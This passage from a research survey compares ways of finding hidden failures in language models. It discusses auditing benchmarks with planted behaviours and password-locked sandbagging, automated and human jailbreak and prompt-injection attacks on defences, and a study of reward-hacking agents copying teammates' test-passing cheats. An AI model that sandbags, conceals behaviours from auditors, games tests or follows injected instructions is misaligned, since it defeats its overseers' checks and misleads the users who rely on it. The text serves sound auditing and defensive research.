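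None of the tools worked well on the secret word, probably because training had suppressed that exact English token. It helped to ask for the word in another language with a prefilled opening. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, so these results measure elicitation more than open-ended discovery.

AuditBench is a harder test. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which cover 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each one and two ways of training the model not to confess. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model with one extra tool at a time, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour, so the score measures whether the agent could put the behaviour into words. The table shows how much the best tool depends on the behaviour. Petri is a program that turns written instructions into test conversations.

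| Planted behaviour | Ordinary chat | With an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes specific AI regulation | 1 of 16 runs | 15 with prefilling or raw text completion when a second model wrote the inputs, 14 with activation oracles, 8 with sparse autoencoders |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise | Rarely | 15 of 16 when the model wrote the user's messages, again with a second model's inputs; no white-box tool helped |
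| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 with Petri |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 with Petri |

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. Adding prefilling, text completion and the ability to write the user's messages made no difference when the agent had to operate these tools itself. When a second model wrote varied inputs for them, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The same inputs were possible in both setups, so much of the gain came from trying a wider range of them, though the second model also ran more prompts per call. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it.

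The white-box results depended heavily on how researchers built the tool. Steering toward honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models made false confessions that misled the agent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a later steering tool that applies the vector differently and computes it from new examples. On the models trained on documents about their own behaviour, the new tool found 83% to 91% of the planted behaviours, compared with about 35% to 39% for the original steering tool and 83% to 87% for the best text tool. The poor first result was therefore weak evidence against searching activations.

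Even with good evidence, the agent didn't always describe the planted behavior correctly. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases. Sparse autoencoders showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation continued. Petri's summaries described this pattern directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. An oracle can fail at an earlier stage. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept may be in the activations without the oracle putting it into words.

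Elicitation can also succeed when identification fails. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train five models, two of which hid their abilities on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to identify those two using prompting, transcripts and probes. It wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two that hid their abilities, so it classified one of the five correctly. Those two had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their text contained little evidence that they were hiding anything. Probes on the activations did better but also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the first team had added as distractions.

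Training each model on a single correct answer restored full performance in every model that had been made to underperform. But it also improved some of the normal models, and the second team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A developer could use this method to find out what a model can do without identifying the password or proving that the model had been made to underperform.

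### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted failure may be unusually easy to find. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret, which left traces throughout the activations and made the white-box tools look unrealistically good. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the AuditBench models may have a similar weakness, because each was trained narrowly on one behaviour.

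Haselhorst and colleagues' results give some support to the objection. Prompts that triggered the backdoors in their eight models scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above harmless ones. They also tried the method on two publicly released Chinese models, to detect censorship of political topics. Sensitive prompts scored 5.0 standard deviations above harmless ones on Qwen and 0.85 on DeepSeek. The behaviours are too different for a clean comparison, but the method did very well on planted failures and clearly worse on those the researchers had not planted.

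Planted failures can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues' first team trained its models specifically to fool auditors, which wouldn't happen with an accidental failure. The models had also learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so auditors had no written reasoning that could reveal the underperformance. But a model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist the one-example training that worked so well on these models. In AuditBench, changing only the training recipe lowered the average success rate from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

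Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that careless training can also hide a failure from some tools. They retrained 80 published models, each with a secret decision rule, using a method that did less damage to the models' general abilities. The logit lens became better at revealing the rule, and it improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. Across 19 models from another collection, its success correlated at 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test. A low score for the logit lens on a damaged model may therefore underestimate how well it would work on an undamaged one.

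Planted failures are sometimes barely present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. If a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the problem may be the model organism rather than the tool.

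It is also unclear whether models store planted failures the way they store natural ones. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which a trigger planted during the original training switches the output language. It compares the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that matter most for ordinary language choice, and finds that three to six heads are on both lists (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43). The backdoor therefore partly reuses the heads that the model ordinarily uses to choose a language. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* finds that, in a model from the same family, language probes still classify the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers, so a tool that looks for signs of French there would miss the switch.

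A natural failure may have no single trigger. If a model gives bad advice in several loosely related situations because of overlaps in its training data, an auditor has no secret string to recover and can only identify the situations and describe what they have in common. The trigger competitions didn't test this kind of auditing, but the auditing studies come closer to it.

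## Human red teams, published practice and failures in use

An ordinary model, unlike one with a planted failure, has no list of failures that a search should find, but human attackers can supply part of one. If someone types a prompt that makes the model misbehave, and a program searched over texts of the same kind without finding such a failure, that is a search miss.

### Four kinds of attack on twelve defences

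Nasr and colleagues varied their methods across the 12 defences they attacked, choosing from gradient-based token search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers based on what they thought would work.

| Kind of attack | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (GCG) | One jailbreak defence | 96% ASR |
| Reinforcement learning | Two jailbreak and two prompt-injection defences | 98% and 100% on the jailbreak defences; every case tried on one injection defence; on the other, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
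| Evolutionary search over text | Eight prompt-injection defences | About 90% or more on six, 71% on PIGuard, 76% on MELON |
| People | Agents with and without prompt-injection defences | At least one success in every challenge |

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods still unreliable for text and recommend searching over text directly, because the space of prompts is vast and discrete and small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Their own experiments hardly test this view, since they ran the gradient attack on only one defence, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning (96% versus 98%). They base the judgement mainly on earlier experience with gradient attacks, which were slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune. Their criticism also applies more to gradients than to token searches, which can work without gradients.

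The evolutionary search used the same algorithm as Rainbow Teaming, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rewriting the attacks, but it sorted them by length and diversity instead of by topic and style. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm mattered much. The search's success rate against MELON was 76% when the attacker model had no information about the defence and 95% when it had full details. The search could write the same texts in both cases, so many of its failures in the first case came from not finding attacks that it could have written.

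### People and programs on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues held an online competition for human attackers, with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an agent would come across while using its tools, then watched what the agent did. The evolutionary search had attacked the same targets in 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence. It succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, so the search failed in nine scenarios where a person found text that worked.

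This doesn't mean that a typical person beats the program. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues give several reasons why the two kinds of result are hard to compare:

- Participants ranged from experts to beginners, so an average over all of them would understate what a skilled attacker can do.
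- A program can make far more attempts than a person in the same time, so counting attempts doesn't measure effort equally.
- Up to 500 people tried each scenario independently, but the search ran once, and its results vary a lot between runs.
- People put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The third difference alone could explain the 100%. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time.

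Success rates per submission are even less useful for comparison. With a defence, they ranged from 0% to 44% and were mostly below 10%. Some models had higher rates with a defence than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate was 29% without a defence and 44% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much weaker. Different people may have entered the two challenges, and the prizes rewarded short prompts, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting.

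### Conversations with several turns

In 2024 the gap between human and automated attacks looked much wider, partly because the automated attacks used only a single turn. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, one of them trained with LAT. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests in a chat window, with at most 30 minutes per person. On the three open models, the red-teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the ALO-ASR of six automated attacks, including PAIR and GCG. On the fourth, a closed model, the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack they tried.

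About 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one turn. Some of them might also have worked as one long prompt, so this figure isn't necessarily the share of failures that a single-prompt search could not express. Li and colleagues didn't limit anyone to a single turn, though they suggest doing so in a future experiment. Their comparison of human and automated attacks therefore can't separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of having a skilled person write them. They urge caution about the size of the gap for this and other reasons, including that the automated attacks ran with default settings.

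Automated attackers have since begun using multi-turn conversations too. *AMT-X* (2026) describes several of them as closing the gap that Li and colleagues found. *NEXUS* (2025) reports success rates of up to 94.8% on GPT-4o within five turns, on requests from the AdvBench benchmark. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker on four models with strong safety training: GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The attacker was trained separately against each model and succeeded on an average of 59.6% of HarmBench requests, with one attempt per request.

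Extra turns probably aren't the whole explanation. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the attacker had not trained against, Feng and colleagues report a 76.0% success rate in an average of three turns. The best method that wrote all its messages in advance, and so couldn't respond to the model's replies, reached 54.8% in seven turns. But the two attackers differ in their training, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to reading the replies.

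Other comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks have similar problems. In *FERRET* (2026), human raters judged 27.4% of 1,000 attacks from a multi-turn framework successful, compared with 6% of its single-turn examples, but the full framework can also use images and improve its own conversation starters. *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn prompts, provides more specific evidence that some categories of attack that look harmless in one turn are much more effective over several. *MT-JailBench* (2026) holds the number of turns, the retries and the judging fixed while varying the parts of an attack. It concludes that progress depends on how a search explores the space of conversations as well as on its size. A search that allows several turns can represent multi-turn attacks, but it may still miss many of them.

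The 2024 result is therefore poor evidence that finding multi-turn failures still takes a person. Various automated attacks also find many failures in recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests with no human expert involved. The models resisted most attacks, but Opus 4.8 gave 1,315 harmful replies, Fable 5 gave 620 and Fable 5.1 gave 1,282, counting only replies that at least four of five judge models confirmed. No human red-teamers attempted the same task, so we can't tell what they would have added.

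### How researchers test defences

Better searches help only if developers use them. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks, collected up to October 2025. Sixteen used handwritten templates, four hid instructions in unusual formats, three had a language model write the attacks, and 14 used optimisation. Those 14 don't all use token search, because the reviewers counted genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning as optimisation, as well as gradient methods. Yet they found that researchers still test defences mainly on fixed templates.

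Nasr and colleagues' detailed results show how misleading a fixed template can be. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) of one standard AgentDojo template with that of the evolutionary search.

| Defence | Llama 3.3 70B, template | Llama 3.3 70B, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
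| Prompt Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 0% | 49% |

On GPT-5 Mini the template never works, even with no defence, so it can't show whether any defence helps. The search suggests that Spotlighting and PIGuard do help this model somewhat. On Llama, the template makes PIGuard look almost perfect, while the search still succeeds 61% of the time. (PIGuard also cuts Llama's success on ordinary tasks from 57% to 31%, so some of its protection may come from stopping the agent doing its job.)

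These figures don't show that template search is weak, because one fixed template is only a single candidate. A search over many combinations of parts might find some of the same failures as the evolutionary search.

### Instructions for people and for programs

Human and automated red-teamers also work from different instructions, which could lead them to find different failures. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Instructions for people more often name a particular domain, such as medicine, and set limits on what participants may do. Those for language models usually assign a role and ask for harmful behaviour in general, and they often tell the model to ignore ethical constraints. Human exercises tend to leave the judging until afterwards, whereas many automated methods feed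 a score back into the search. If people find a medical failure that a program misses, it may be only because they were told to look at medicine.

Feffer and colleagues then tested how much instructions matter. They took five real sets of instructions written for people and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. One attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, used the 45 versions to write prompts, which PAIR then refined. They ran 22,500 attacks on five open models, and 20,812 of the attacks gave usable results.

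More detailed instructions didn't consistently raise the attack success rate. For harms to people's autonomy, the rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest wording to 15.3% with the most specific, and for physical harm it fell from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% with the most specific wording. Because the more specific instructions also have different targets, a lower rate can mean that the model is more resistant to attacks involving the named harm, rather than that the search got worse at finding the same failures.

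Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't. The examples may not be the cause, because this compares two of the original sets of instructions with the other three, and the two groups differ in many other ways. A language model did all the attacking, so the experiment doesn't show how the wording would affect human attackers.

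Feffer and colleagues nevertheless call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery", which is largely right for free-form search. The instructions change which texts the attacker model is likely to write, so if they never mention a subject, finding no failures on it is weak evidence that the target model is safe there.

### Failures that depend on other agents

Most instructions and searches assume that a single model or agent is under attack. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a failure that depends on what other agents have done. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In 17 experiments, agents received programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. Their instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told them to report any task they could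 not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

In the first experiment, which used only GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents whose file showed an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied widely between models. In a later experiment, seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate by 77 percentage points, to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's by 41 points, to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

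Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test, so the label can't be the only reason agents copy it. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

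Vaid did not run an attack search, so we can only infer what one would have missed. A search might vary the user's request to one agent but leave the agent's files unchanged. If the cheating depends on a record of teammates' work that the request can't supply, no candidate in that search will trigger it, which makes it a structural miss. Many tests of single agents probably also vary the request and leave the files unchanged.

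A search that can write the whole prompt, however, can include a made-up record, so failing to try one would be a search miss. Vaid planted the record in many of the experiments, and two small open models that received the task files inside their prompts also cheated more when those files included an accepted cheat. Even a single sentence can be enough. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone read that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. A template with a slot for other agents' work, with options such as "none", "honest" and "accepted cheat", would probably expose the weakness within a few tries, if its designer thought to add the slot.

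A test of one agent can reveal that it copies cheats, but not how many of 256 agents will end up cheating, because that depends on which agents see whose work and when. No prompt to one agent can produce that outcome, so the spread of cheating would remain a structural miss.

An activation search might also bring out the cheating without any record. In Llama 3.1 8B, Vaid measured an internal signal on a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49. Raising this signal directly might make the model cheat, though Vaid didn't try it.

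### What failures in use can show

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such cheating starts or spreads in deployed systems. Reports of failures in use come from those systems. An activation search can find failures that no input can trigger, whereas the reported failures happened on inputs that the system received.

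Nobody knows how many failures a deployed system has in total. People notice some, report fewer and publish fewer still, and dramatic failures are more likely to be published than subtle ones. If a search reproduces 10 of 40 reported failures, it has missed three quarters of those, but the share it has missed of all failures could be higher or lower.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals, and estimate the total from the overlap between two samples. If users report $n_1$ failures, a search finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimate is

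$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

With 40 reported failures, 50 found by the search and 10 in common, the formula gives an estimate of 200 failures in total. It assumes that being on one list makes a failure no more likely to be on the other. Users and searches probably both find the easy failures first, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The formula also requires a rule for deciding when two failures are the same, and different wordings of one weakness can easily be counted as several.

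Reports of failures also seldom record which searches the developer ran beforehand. Suppose a customer gets the discount code out of the shop's assistant in the earlier example. If the developer had already run 15,000 varied conversations without finding the leak, the miss would be informative, because a search of that size should find it about 95% of the time. A miss after only 20 handwritten prompts would show little more than that the developer hadn't searched much. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each search's representation, objective, judge and budget.

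Running the missing search afterwards is only a partial remedy. Anyone who knows about the leak will be tempted to add a slot for order numbers, which makes the search look better than it would have been. In a fairer test, someone who hasn't heard about the failure would design the search and run it on the same version of the model, with the same tools, files and other agents.
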